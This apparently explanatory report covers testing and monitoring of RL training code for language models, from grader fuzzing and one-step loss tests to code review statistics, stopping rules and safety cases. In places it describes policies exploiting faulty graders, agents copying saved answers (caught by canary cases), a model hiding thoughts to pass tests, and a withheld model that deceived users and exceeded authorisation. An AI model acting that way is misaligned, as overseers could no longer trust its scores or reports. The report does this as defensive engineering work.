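A test should run all the code between the model's raw text and the final reward, including the code that extracts the answer. Testing only the comparison with the correct answer would miss a parser that cuts off the last line. Verma lists the extraction code among the first things to check when a run's reward stays at zero.

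A checker must be tested on correct outputs as well as faulty ones. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tried jsonschema, a standard checker for structured data, on 80 faulty tool calls. It accepted none of them because it had failed to parse them. The result looked perfect because the set contained no correct calls that could have revealed this failure.

Handwritten examples cover only the mistakes someone thought of, so Ray also generated wrong outputs systematically, a technique called fuzzing. For maths problems, these included outputs that mention the right number and then give a different final answer. A deliberately faulty grader, which looked for the first number in the text, accepted 83 percent of the wrong outputs. A simple search that kept and varied the outputs that scored well ended with an average reward of 0.97, although only 15 percent of its outputs were right.

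Ray then repaired the faulty graders one check at a time. The grader for tool calls at first accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name reduced this to 374, and then checking the values passed to the tool reduced it to 187. The size of each reduction depends on the order of the checks, since a check can't catch wrong calls that an earlier one has already caught. The counts also depend on the mix of errors that Ray generated. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs, so developers should read the wrongly accepted outputs as well as count them.

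#### Boundary cases

Many mistakes show only at the edge of a rule. The checker described earlier, which accepts answers that are off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or more, behaves correctly on every smaller reference answer. Testing it with off-by-one answers to references of 9,999 and 10,000 would reveal the problem.

Empty inputs are another kind of edge. Suppose the grader stores the result of each test in a list:

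```python
reward = 1.0 if all(results) else 0.0
```

If the tests fail to load, the list of test results is empty. Python's `all` returns true for an empty list, so every program earns the full reward. Boundary tests can catch this error, but they miss faults unrelated to edge cases, such as a grader that accepts any output containing a particular word.

#### Changes with a known effect

Sometimes nobody can say exactly what score an output deserves, especially when the grader is a neural network. Developers can still change the output and check whether the score responds as it should:

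```python
assert reward(task, renamed) == reward(task, good)  # new variable names
assert reward(task, padded) < reward(task, good)    # 40 useless extra lines
```

The second line matters when a reward has several terms. In the earlier example with a length penalty, if the length term is reversed, the correct 20-line program still scores higher than the wrong 10-line one, so a test that only compares good with bad would pass. But the padded program now scores higher than the short one, so the second line correctly fails.

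Tests that check whether two versions of a correct program get the same score can't detect a reversed grader on their own, because the grader rejects both versions. A grader that gives everything the same score also passes these tests.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) applies the idea to whole models. It replaces one example in a batch and checks that the model's outputs for the other examples stay the same. This test revealed a bug in GCViT, a published image model whose predictions for one picture depended on which other pictures were in the batch. The same test would suit a grader that scores several outputs at once but should judge each one separately.

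#### Scripted policies

When the reward depends on a series of actions, developers can write a few simple policies by hand and compare their totals:

```python
assert total_reward(solver) > total_reward(idle)
assert total_reward(solver) > total_reward(saboteur)
```

On Jueng's grid, dropping the minus sign from the pit's penalty makes walking into the nearest pit worth about 8.29, more than reaching the goal, so the second line fails. With a pit reward of +5, the goal is still worth more and the test passes, even though Jueng's agent kept ending up in a pit. Scripted policies show which behaviour earns more, but the agent may still fail to find it.

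Testing a policy that does nothing can reveal a faulty grader. *LEGO-RL* reports one fault in which the grader applied the known correct fix before running the tests. An idle agent would have earned full marks, which would have made the fault obvious. Developers can check for other loopholes with a scripted cheat, but they have to think of the cheat first. For CoastRunners, they would have had to imagine the boat circling in the lagoon.

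### Testing the update

All the tests so far would pass if the loss had the wrong sign. They run the reward code, which is correct, and stop before the code that turns rewards into changes to the weights. To find a sign error in the loss, a test has to carry out a real update on a small model and measure what changed:

```python
before = log_prob(policy, good) - log_prob(policy, bad)
training_step(policy, outputs=[good, bad])   # the production code
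after = log_prob(policy, good) - log_prob(policy, bad)
assert after > before
```

A test can use the earlier policy, which has two possible answers and is right 30 percent of the time. The test gives it one right answer and one wrong one, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. One step with a learning rate of 1 should raise the probability of the right answer to about 35.5 percent. If the sign is wrong, that probability falls to 25 percent.

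It may seem simpler to check only that the good output becomes more likely. That works for two short answers with nothing in common, but it can fail on correct code when the outputs share most of their text. Let *g* and *b* be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The step moves the weights by η(*g* − *b*)/4, so for a small step

$$\Delta \log \pi(\text{good}) \approx \tfrac{\eta}{4}\, g\cdot(g-b), \qquad \Delta\big[\log \pi(\text{good}) - \log \pi(\text{bad})\big] \approx \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,\lVert g-b\rVert^2.$$

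The first expression can be negative if *b* points the same way as *g* and is longer, but the second is never negative. This guarantee holds for plain gradient steps. If the loss divides by length, the two outputs should have the same length.

#### The KL penalty needs a separate test

The one-step test can't detect a reversed KL penalty if the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The KL divergence and its gradient are then both zero, so the penalty doesn't affect the first update, whatever its sign.

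A second test can start from a policy that has already moved away from the reference model and give every output the same reward, so that only the penalty acts. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives the first one 0.9. The test feeds in nine copies of the first answer and one of the second, which matches the policy's probabilities and removes sampling noise. After one small step, the KL divergence should have clearly fallen. A reversed penalty raises it, and the faulty penalty described earlier, whose gradient averages zero, leaves it unchanged, so the test catches both mistakes.

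OpenAI's 2019 bug shows why both tests are useful. A test of the KL penalty alone would have passed because the penalty's two sign flips cancelled. A test of the reward model would also have passed. But the one-step test, given a cheerful continuation and an explicit one, would have failed because the step would have made the explicit one more likely. This test measures the final direction, so it works however many times the code flips each sign. It would have had to run on the refactored production code, since a separate copy of the old code would still have been correct.

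#### Checks on the first loss value

In supervised learning, the first loss value can reveal a sign error. An untrained model that sorts inputs into *C* classes gives each class a probability of about 1/*C*, so its loss should be close to ln *C*, or 2.30 for ten classes. Gwardys includes this among the tool's 18 checks. If the minus sign is missing, the loss starts near −2.30. The check doesn't catch labels in the wrong column, because an untrained model gives wrong labels about the same probability as right ones, and the loss still starts near 2.30.

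Another popular check is to train the model repeatedly on one batch and see whether the loss falls. This is good at finding broken connections in a network, but it misses a reversed loss, which also falls because the optimiser lowers whatever number it is given.

### Testing the whole training loop

#### A tiny task with a known best policy

One update shows which way training moves the model but not where it ends up. To check the final result, developers can train a toy model to completion on a task whose best policy they have already calculated, such as the earlier example with three continuations.

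The comparison has to detect changes in rare outputs. In that example, GRPO's version of the KL penalty raises the share of explicit text from 0.0006 percent to 0.12 percent, and a test that allows an error of one percentage point would miss the change. The difference is obvious in the natural logarithms of the probabilities, which are about −12.0 and −6.7.

The toy task also has to include the conditions that would expose a mistake. A task whose answers are all one token long can't reveal an error in how the code weights long and short answers, and one whose episodes never reach a time limit can't reveal that the code wrongly treats the limit as an ending. Pardo and colleagues' grid, which has a small reward nearby and a larger one further away, would be a good test for the time-limit mistake.

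#### Comparison with an independent implementation

Developers can also calculate the same quantity in two ways. To check gradient accumulation, they can process a batch whole and then in pieces:

```python
whole = loss(batch)
pieces = accumulated_loss(split(batch))
assert abs(whole - pieces) < tolerance
```

With the two unequal micro-batches from the earlier example, the faulty averaging code would give 1.5 instead of about 1.01.

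Choosing the tolerance is harder for large systems. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. If the tolerance is too small, correct code fails, and if it is too large, real errors pass. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool that sets tolerances from an analysis of rounding error and compares distributed training with a simpler reference program. The tool found 11 known silent bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a library for training models on many processors.

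The best evidence for this method comes from *Plumbline* (2026), which describes a checking system in use at Amazon. The system found 61 problems in language-model training, 32 of them silent. Comparisons with a trusted reference were the first checks to find 29 of the 32. The system's developers report these numbers but give no comparable count of the problems it missed.

Comparing two programs doesn't reveal a mistake that both contain. Liu and colleagues found the unwanted division by length in all five public PPO implementations they examined, so comparing any two of them would not have exposed it. When two graders disagree, someone has to decide which is right. In Ray's tests, the Math-Verify library accepted 10 of 60 outputs that Ray had marked as wrong. The accepted outputs contained the right value in running text, but not in the format that Ray's stricter grader required. Whether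 Math-Verify was wrong to accept them depends on whether the task required that format.

#### Cases that no honest system can pass

Wahi recommends planting canary cases in a test suite, which are cases that no honest agent can pass. A perfect score then becomes evidence of cheating. One way to build such a case is to ask for a random code that exists only in the answer file:

```python
secret = secrets.token_hex(8)
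task = "What is the 16-character code for this contract?"
save_answer(task, secret)
```

Wahi's 47 contract cases could have been supplemented with three canaries, which are cases an honest agent can't pass. An honest agent would then have scored at most 47 out of 50, and a score of 50 would have revealed the agents that copied saved answers.

Canaries can test graders too. Suppose a coding task has two tests, one expecting 4 and the other 5 for the same input. No program can pass both, so a correct grader never gives a reward, but a grader with `<` in place of `>=` rewards every attempt.

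Before training, developers can run the canaries on the starting model and on a script that searches for answer files. They should keep canaries out of the training updates, because rewarding the model for finding the secret would teach it to look for it. If no agent passes, that is weaker evidence than a pass, because the trained model may find a leak that the starting model could not.

### Testing the tests with planted faults

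In mutation testing, developers measure how good their tests are by putting small faults in the code on purpose and counting how many the tests detect. Each altered version of the code is a mutant, and a test kills a mutant by failing on it.

The grading rule `share >= 1.0` has five simple mutants, one for each of Python's other comparison operators. The table shows the rewards they give to programs that pass none, half or all of their tests.

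| Rule | Share = 0 | Share = 0.5 | Share = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` (correct) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `<` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `!=` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `<=` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `>` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `==` | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Test scores of 0 and 0.5 expose `<`, `!=` and `<=`, but they can't expose `>`, which correctly gives both programs nothing. Only a score of exactly 1.0 does. No test can kill `==`, because a share never exceeds 1.0 and the two rules therefore behave identically. Such a mutant is called equivalent, and developers leave it out when they work out the percentage killed. (If they later added bonus points that took scores above 1.0, it would stop being equivalent.)

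Changing the pass mark creates more mutants. If it becomes 0.9, all three test scores still produce the right reward, so the tests miss the change. Adding a score of 0.95, from a program that passes 19 of 20 tests, kills that mutant.

The same method shows where in the training code a set of tests would miss a fault. The next table applies it to five faults, using the reward with the length penalty and a KL penalty in the loss. The first one-step test starts with the policy equal to the reference model and uses outputs of the same length.

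| Planted fault | Good output beats bad one | Padded program scores lower | One step, good and bad output | One step, equal rewards | Whole batch against pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `<` | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Length term reversed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Whole loss reversed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| KL penalty reversed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
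| Averages of unequal batches averaged | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

Each fault gets past at least three of the five tests. A team that tested only its grader, however thoroughly, would miss the last three faults.

#### Mutation testing for trained agents

Mutation testing is harder for trained agents, because two agents trained with identical code can differ by chance. Thomas and colleagues built the tool μPRL to deal with this. They derived 15 kinds of mutation from their collection of real faults and implemented eight. These change the discount factor, the length of training, when learning starts, the amount of experience per update, two settings for exploration, and two settings for updating a second copy of the network.

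For each altered setting, the researchers train ten pairs of agents, one normal and one mutated, with the same random seed within each pair. They count each agent's successes in a set of test situations and apply Fisher's exact test, which estimates how easily chance could explain the difference between two counts. If the normal agent succeeds 45 times out of 50, the test detects a mutated partner that succeeds 30 times but not one that succeeds 42 times. An altered setting counts as killed when the test detects a difference in at least half of the pairs, ignoring pairs in which the mutated agent did better.

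Thomas and colleagues discarded mutants that were indistinguishable from normal agents even in the training situations. They also discarded mutants that failed in more than 90 percent of the training situations where the normal agent succeeded, since any test would find them. They then compared easy test situations, which the normal agent handled by a wide margin, with hard ones, which a neural network picked because it predicted the mutant would fail there. The table gives the average share of mutated agents detected; the abbreviations are names of learning algorithms.

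| Simulated task | Algorithm | Easy situations | Hard situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | DQN | 66% | 71% |
| Balancing a pole | PPO | 45% | 55% |
| Landing a spacecraft | DQN | 31% | 77% |
| Landing a spacecraft | PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking a car | SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking a car | TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | TQC | 5% | 10% |

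Except in pole balancing, tests that used easy situations missed most of the mutants, so a test set can look extensive and still detect very little. The rows are not strictly comparable because each averages over a different set of mutations.

None of the 15 mutations reverses the reward, so these figures don't measure how often such tests would detect a sign error. The method also requires training ten more agents for every altered setting, which is manageable for a simulated pole but not for a large language model. Mutating the grader or a single update step doesn't require this extra training.

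#### Planted faults and real ones

A tool can score well on planted bugs and still miss real ones. Gwardys tested one such tool by planting 17 kinds of silent bug in 191 models from families that weren't used to develop it. The tool detected 78 percent of the bugs, compared with 48 percent for a program that monitors training. But only 3 of 28 real PyTorch bugs that other researchers had reproduced from Stack Overflow were of a kind that testing the model before training could detect. The same was true of 3 out of 18 silent training errors from another collection.

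According to Gwardys, *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) found that only a minority of the faults in five collections of supposedly real bugs met its conditions for realism. Many of the programs also contain several faults at once. One digit classifier listed in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) has the wrong activation function, the wrong loss, and a poor learning rate and training length. A tool that detects a problem in that program might still miss a single reversed sign in an otherwise correct one.

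## What do code review, monitoring and stopping rules catch?

Tests that run before training catch only the mistakes someone thought to test for. The next chance to find an error is code review, when a colleague reads the change.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Most software teams work with pull requests. A programmer proposes a change, and a colleague compares the old and new lines and approves the change before it joins the shared code. Here is an invented pull request that tidies up a loss function:

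```python
# before
loss = -(advantage * logp).mean() + beta * kl

# after
objective = (advantage * logp).mean() - beta * kl
loss = objective
```

The new version names the quantity that training should raise, which makes the formula easier to read. But the optimiser lowers `loss`, so the last line needs a minus sign. Without it, training discourages good outputs and rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model. A reviewer could easily approve this, because the objective's formula is correct and the last line only copies a number.

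Written sign conventions would help:

```python
# advantage: positive means better than the group's average
# kl: higher means further from the reference model
# loss: the optimiser LOWERS this number
```

Comments go out of date, so the reviewer should also see scores calculated on a fixed set of examples before and after the change. A refactor should leave every score unchanged. If the change is meant to alter the reward, its author can write down beforehand which scores should rise or fall.

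Configuration files need the same treatment. Suppose a settings file contains `length_weight: -0.01`, and the code adds this weight times the number of lines to the reward. Someone who thinks of the setting as a penalty of 0.01 per line deletes the minus sign. As in the earlier length-penalty example, a correct 60-line program then scores 1.6 and a correct 20-line one only 1.2. These scores make it obvious that longer programs now earn more, but a reviewer who sees only the edited line has to remember whether the code adds or subtracts the weight.

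*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* lists another mistake of this kind, a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. At 0.3, a 10-point treasure five steps away counts for about 0.02 points, and a 1-point treasure one step away counts for 0.3. At 0.99, they count for about 9.5 and 0.99 points.

Reward scores would not have exposed the faulty loss function, so a change to the loss also needs the result of the one-step test described earlier.

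Reviewers should also see a few sample outputs, each with its reward and the exact text the grader received. That text would have exposed the leaked reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI. Sample outputs may also make an AI reviewer more useful. In Yan and Hewitt's experiment, a language model that saw only outputs and rewards recognised that the coding reward was inverted. This was an easy case, because the reward was wrong throughout.

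### How often do reviewers find such faults?

Many people can read code without noticing an error, as happened with the division by response length in public PPO code.

Some faults are also in code that a team's reviewers never open. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, traced 88 silent training errors to their causes. The user's own code caused 32 percent, training frameworks another 32 percent, and mathematical routines, hardware and compilers most of the rest. Seventy of the 88 errors came from public GitHub issues, many of them about libraries, so the sample probably overstates the libraries' share. Even so, a library upgrade can change what a training run does without anyone editing the team's code, so it is worth the same before-and-after comparison as a refactor.

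A team can test its reviewers with the method from the previous section, by planting small faults in proposed changes and counting how many the reviewers report. Someone has to make sure the planted faults never reach a real run. If reviewers find 14 out of 20, the catch rate is 70 percent, but with so few faults the true rate could be from about 46 to 88 percent.

### AI-written code

Reviewers now have more code to read. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. This self-reported figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the code contained or who checked it.

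*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to use AI to double its merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached this target after ten months.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
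| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of pull requests more than tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure misses many kinds of defect. It would be an especially poor guide to training code. The company sells customer-support software, and when a feature breaks, someone is likely to complain and a developer can undo the change. When a reward is reversed, nobody complains until someone notices how the model behaves. So neither the study nor Anthropic's figure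 shows whether AI-written code has made specification errors more or less common.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides evidence closer to training code, using data on open-source AI research projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for pull requests with such traces was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it.

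Other studies give mixed evidence on how carefully people check AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, although maintainers may have looked at some without leaving a comment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of human review than human code did. These findings can both be true if many changes get no review and the rest get a longer one. The extra rounds could reflect closer reading or worse code, and none of these figures measures how many faults reviewers found or missed.

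AI reviewers haven't clearly relieved the pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers, who reported that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. A model reviewing its own reward code may also misread a sign convention the same way it did when writing the code.

### How many episodes does someone have to read?

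Once training starts, the simplest check is to read some episodes, together with their rewards and the grader's input. If an error affects a fraction *f* of episodes at random, the chance that *n* randomly chosen episodes include at least one affected episode is

$$1 - (1-f)^n, \qquad \text{which reaches 95 percent when } n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}.$$

For small *f*, this is roughly 3/*f*. The table applies the formula to the reported shares of episodes or samples in which reward code could read the chain of thought, and to one hypothetical rate.

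| Case | Affected share | Episodes to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 199 |
| Hypothetical rarer error | 0.5% | 598 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the smaller error) | 0.01% | 29,956 |

One person could read 36 episodes in a day or two if they are short. Nearly 30,000 would need a program.

The formula assumes that readers recognise the error when they see it. If they miss half of the affected episodes, an 8 percent error is as hard to find as a 4 percent error, and they need to read 74 episodes instead of 36. The error must also be visible in what they read. Someone who read only the model's outputs could have gone through thousands of episodes without learning that the grader had access to the reasoning.

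The formula also requires episodes sampled from the whole run, and this is where sampling most easily goes wrong. Training environments come from different teams and use different code, so a bug often affects every episode in a few environments and none elsewhere. Suppose 8 percent of environments have such a bug. Reading 36 episodes from one randomly chosen environment gives an 8 percent chance of seeing it, rather than the 95 percent the formula gives, because if the bug is absent from the first episode, it is absent from the other 35 too.

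Suppose instead that a run has 200 environments of equal size and one is broken, so the bug affects 0.5 percent of episodes. Random sampling takes 598 episodes to find the bug with 95 percent confidence. Reading one episode from each environment takes 200 episodes and is certain to find it. If the broken environment is smaller and supplies only 0.01 percent of the episodes, random sampling takes 29,956, while reading one per environment still takes 200.

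Sampling episodes from each environment separately saves much less reading when the bug is also rare within the environment it affects. If it affects 8 percent of the episodes in one of 200 equal-sized environments, finding it takes 7,488 episodes sampled across the run, or 7,200 if reviewers read 36 from each environment.

Developers also have to read samples throughout training. If they read them every 500 steps, a bug introduced just after one reading can affect nearly 500 updates before the next. Reading an extra sample after every change to the code, the settings or the mix of environments would shorten that delay when it is most likely to matter.

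### Alarms and independent scores

Automatic alarms can watch a run continuously, but each signal is blind to some errors.

| Signal | An error that should set off an alarm | An error that may not |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Reversed loss: the reward falls from the start | Reversed grader: the reward rises |
| Output length | Reversed length penalty | Reversed comparison, if right and wrong outputs are equally long |
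| KL divergence from the reference model | Reversed KL penalty | Reversed score with a working KL penalty |
| Score from separately written code | Reversed grader | Random rewards, if the model improves anyway |

OpenAI's 2019 bug belongs in the third row. If that run adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near a target, the chart would have looked normal while the model wrote explicit text.

Independent scoring is most useful when developers compare individual verdicts as well as averages. Suppose that in a healthy run the training grader and a second scorer disagree on 5 percent of outputs. A sample of 100 would then contain about 5 disagreements, give or take 2 or so by chance. If a bug reverses the training grader's verdict on a tenth of the outputs, the expected number rises to 14, which is easy to notice. If it reverses one verdict in a hundred, the number rises only to about 6, which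 is within the range of chance. Developers have to keep making the comparison throughout the run, because the policy may learn to trigger an error that was rare at the start.

Alarm limits are hard to set because measurements also change quickly in a healthy run. Jiang and colleagues tried standard methods for detecting unusual values in the loss, accuracy and gradient size. With every setting they tried, these methods raised alarms throughout training, for example because the loss was falling fast. To separate real detections from noise, they reran each faulty program with the bug fixed and ignored any alarm that occurred in both runs.

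### Rules inferred from healthy runs

Jiang and Huang (2026) argue in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* that signals such as loss and accuracy are too coarse and too infrequent to catch many training errors. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes the same difficulty at TikTok's parent company, where large jobs can stall or drift off course without an error message that points to the cause.

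Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that checks the individual steps of training rather than the loss. It first records a run of a training program that is known to work, including which functions the program calls and how the model and optimiser change. It then proposes rules of a few general types, such as "these two values stay equal" or "this function always changes the weights". For each rule, it looks for a condition that separates the cases where the rule holds from those where it fails, and discards the rule if it can't find one. During a new run, it checks the remaining rules continuously.

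The training of BLOOM, a large open language model, shows why the conditions matter. The run used 384 processors for three and a half months. Most layers were split across several processors, but some small layers were copied to each one, and the copies should have stayed identical. A bug in DeepSpeed limited the size of the updates to those layers on only one processor, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating something else. TrainCheck inferred the rule "weights stay equal across processors, if the layer is not split" from a run on a few processors. In a reproduction, the bug took effect in the second training step and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

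Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors. TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step of the fault taking effect. The alarms on loss, accuracy and gradients together detected only 2, and in both the model had stopped learning altogether. TrainCheck identified the exact cause of 10 errors and came close to the cause of the other 8. The 2 errors it missed were a miscount of training steps, which ended the run too early, and a fault in the code that saves the model.

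None of the 20 errors was in a reward or a grader. TrainCheck would probably miss a reversed comparison, because the reversed code calls the same functions in the same order and the weights still change at every step. TrainCheck also doesn't track ordinary Python numbers, including rewards stored that way. For the model's large arrays of numbers, it stores only a fingerprint, which shows whether two arrays are equal but not whether a value has the wrong sign.

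TrainCheck also needs a correct program to learn from. Gwardys calls this the main difference from torchtest2, whose handwritten rules need only a model and one batch of data. If every available example contained the same mistake, TrainCheck could learn it as a rule.

Developers can write rules about the objective themselves:

```python
assert reasoning not in grader_input
assert all(r == 0 for r in rewards_of(known_bad_outputs))
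```

The first line would have stopped a run as soon as a grader received the chain of thought. OpenAI's scan of its past runs automates this kind of check.

### From an alarm to a repair

An alarm shows that something is wrong, but developers still have to find the line that caused it. Researchers have built many tools that explain what a reinforcement-learning agent responds to, and some evidence suggests that they help people recognise a fault. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* cites a 2021 study by Olson and colleagues of an agent that played Space Invaders without being able to see its own ship. People with no expertise identified the flaw 57 percent of the time at first, and 90 percent of the time after they had seen altered game scenes that would have changed the agent's choice.

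Recognising a flaw is easier than repairing it. The paper proposes to measure repair directly, but it has published only a design and no results, and its repairs would come from an AI coding agent, not from people. The coding agent would get a broken agent and one explanation tool, and its score would be

$$\frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where *P* is performance on the task. If the broken agent scores 20, a clean one 100 and the repaired one 60, the repair score is 0.5. Each tool would get credit only for what it adds to the score of a coding agent that has no explanation tool. In another comparison, the coding agent would get a plain description of the fault, which would show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the bug and how much in fixing it.

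The researchers predict that at least one tool will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a symptom rather than the cause. That seems plausible for reward bugs. A tool might correctly show that an agent avoids the large treasure, and a developer might respond by increasing exploration when the fault is a mistyped reward.

### Who may stop a run?

The Andon cord that Ziegler and colleagues proposed would have let any labeller stop training. Under OpenAI's more recent rules, that job belongs to staff who respond to automatic alerts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish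 within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI wrote these rules for models that misbehave, but their default of pausing when uncertain would also suit coding errors. Nobody has to prove that something is wrong before stopping an expensive run, and the run loses no training time if staff can dismiss the alert within 30 minutes.

A rule that depends on people responding fails if they are asleep, as the researchers were in 2019. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that a training run should pause automatically when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. This helps only if something raises the alert, and a system built to detect hacking or data theft would not be designed to catch a reversed length penalty.

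### Repair and continue, go back, or start again

After a pause to fix the code, restoring a copy of the weights saved before the error undoes its effects at once. Training on from the current weights can take many steps to do the same. The earlier policy with two possible answers, for example, needs eleven correct steps after ten reversed ones to get back to where it started.

Real training recovers even less easily, because it learns from sampled outputs instead of exact averages. If the model now gives a right answer only once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight outputs includes it less than 1 percent of the time. But if a bug affected few rewards and the saved copy is weeks old, the progress lost by going back to it may matter more than the damage.

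To go back to a clean copy of the model, a team has to know when the error began. Suppose the team saves a copy every 500 steps, a faulty change takes effect at step 6,200, and someone notices at step 7,000. The last clean copy is from step 6,000, so the team has to repeat 1,000 steps. If the fault was there from the start, the team has to repeat all 7,000. It should restore the optimiser's stored state as well as the weights, since many optimisers keep running averages of past updates.

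The faulty model's outputs may also have been used to train another model, or the faulty model may have served as a grader. Restoring one checkpoint would not undo those effects. In September, OpenAI proposed keeping records that make it easy to find every later use of a misaligned model, according to IT之家. The same records would also help after a coding error.

### Release checks and safety cases

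Testing before release is a company's last chance to catch an error internally. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found that it deceived users more than its predecessor and went beyond what they had authorised. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which draws on press coverage, OpenAI hopes to keep the base model and run the reinforcement learning again. Nobody has attributed the problem to a coding mistake, but behavioural tests can catch a problem without identifying its cause. However, someone has to test for the right behaviour, and a model that omits certain thoughts from its reasoning may pass every test.

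An audit of the training records could fill part of that gap. Auditors can rescore stored episodes from every environment with separately written code and compare the results with the rewards the model received. This requires complete records. OpenAI's proposal recommends keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The proposal also recommends that AI agents and people review training datasets, and that graders be unable to see the model's reasoning.

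Under the main part of the proposal, the team would submit a safety case before each frontier reinforcement-learning run begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Several senior managers would review OpenAI's version, and any one of them could veto the run. They would also answer for incidents in their performance reviews.

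Whether a safety case catches a specification error depends on its evidence. In every case of leaked reasoning that a company reported as a mistake, the plan was that graders would not see the reasoning. Managers who review only the design document will approve it, however many of them read it, because they are all checking the intended objective. The claim that graders cannot see the reasoning needs evidence from the production code, such as samples of grader input from every environment or the results of a one-step test. If a safety case had to include that evidence, someone would have to run checks that are easy to skip.

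OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September, and thezvi thought fully implementing them would be a large improvement but perhaps not enough. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow releases.

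Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, and that stricter security for research environments caused significant delays. In August, OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. Most of this added computing and delay comes from containing capable models, and checks for coding errors take much less work. Redwood Research estimated that catching most leaks of reasoning to graders takes about two person-weeks.

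If an undetected error would force a team to repeat a whole run, a check that adds 1 percent to the computing bill saves money on computing if it prevents more than one repeat in every hundred runs. For a small experiment that takes an afternoon to repeat, a long approval process would take more time than it saves, and a before-and-after table with a few sample outputs is probably enough.

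## How bad could a sign error be in a far more capable system?

In 2019 a sign error made GPT-2 write explicit text, and the harm ended with the training run. Several writers on AI safety worry that the same kind of mistake could lead to something worse than human extinction if it happened in an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at nearly every intellectual task.

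The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), two years before OpenAI described its bug. He calls an AGI a hyperexistential risk if its outcome would be "worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips". The paperclips refer to a standard example in the field, an AGI that converts everything into paperclips because it has no other goal. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) defines a related term, suffering risk or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, whatever the cause.

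### Why an exact reversal could be worse than a random error

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and a system that maximises the function tries to bring about the outcome with the highest number. Suppose a utility function *V* perfectly represents what people value. A system that maximises *V* aims for the best possible future, but changing one sign would make it maximise −*V* and aim for the worst. A small fault could cause that change. Yudkowsky's example is a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the computer's memory.

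How bad the reversal is depends on what the objective measures.

| What the objective adds up | What its exact reversal favours |
|---|---|
| Paperclips | A world without paperclips |
| Happiness, ignoring suffering | A world without happiness, such as one with nobody in it |
| Happiness minus suffering | As much suffering and as little happiness as possible |
| Everything people value, in the right proportions | The worst outcome by human standards |

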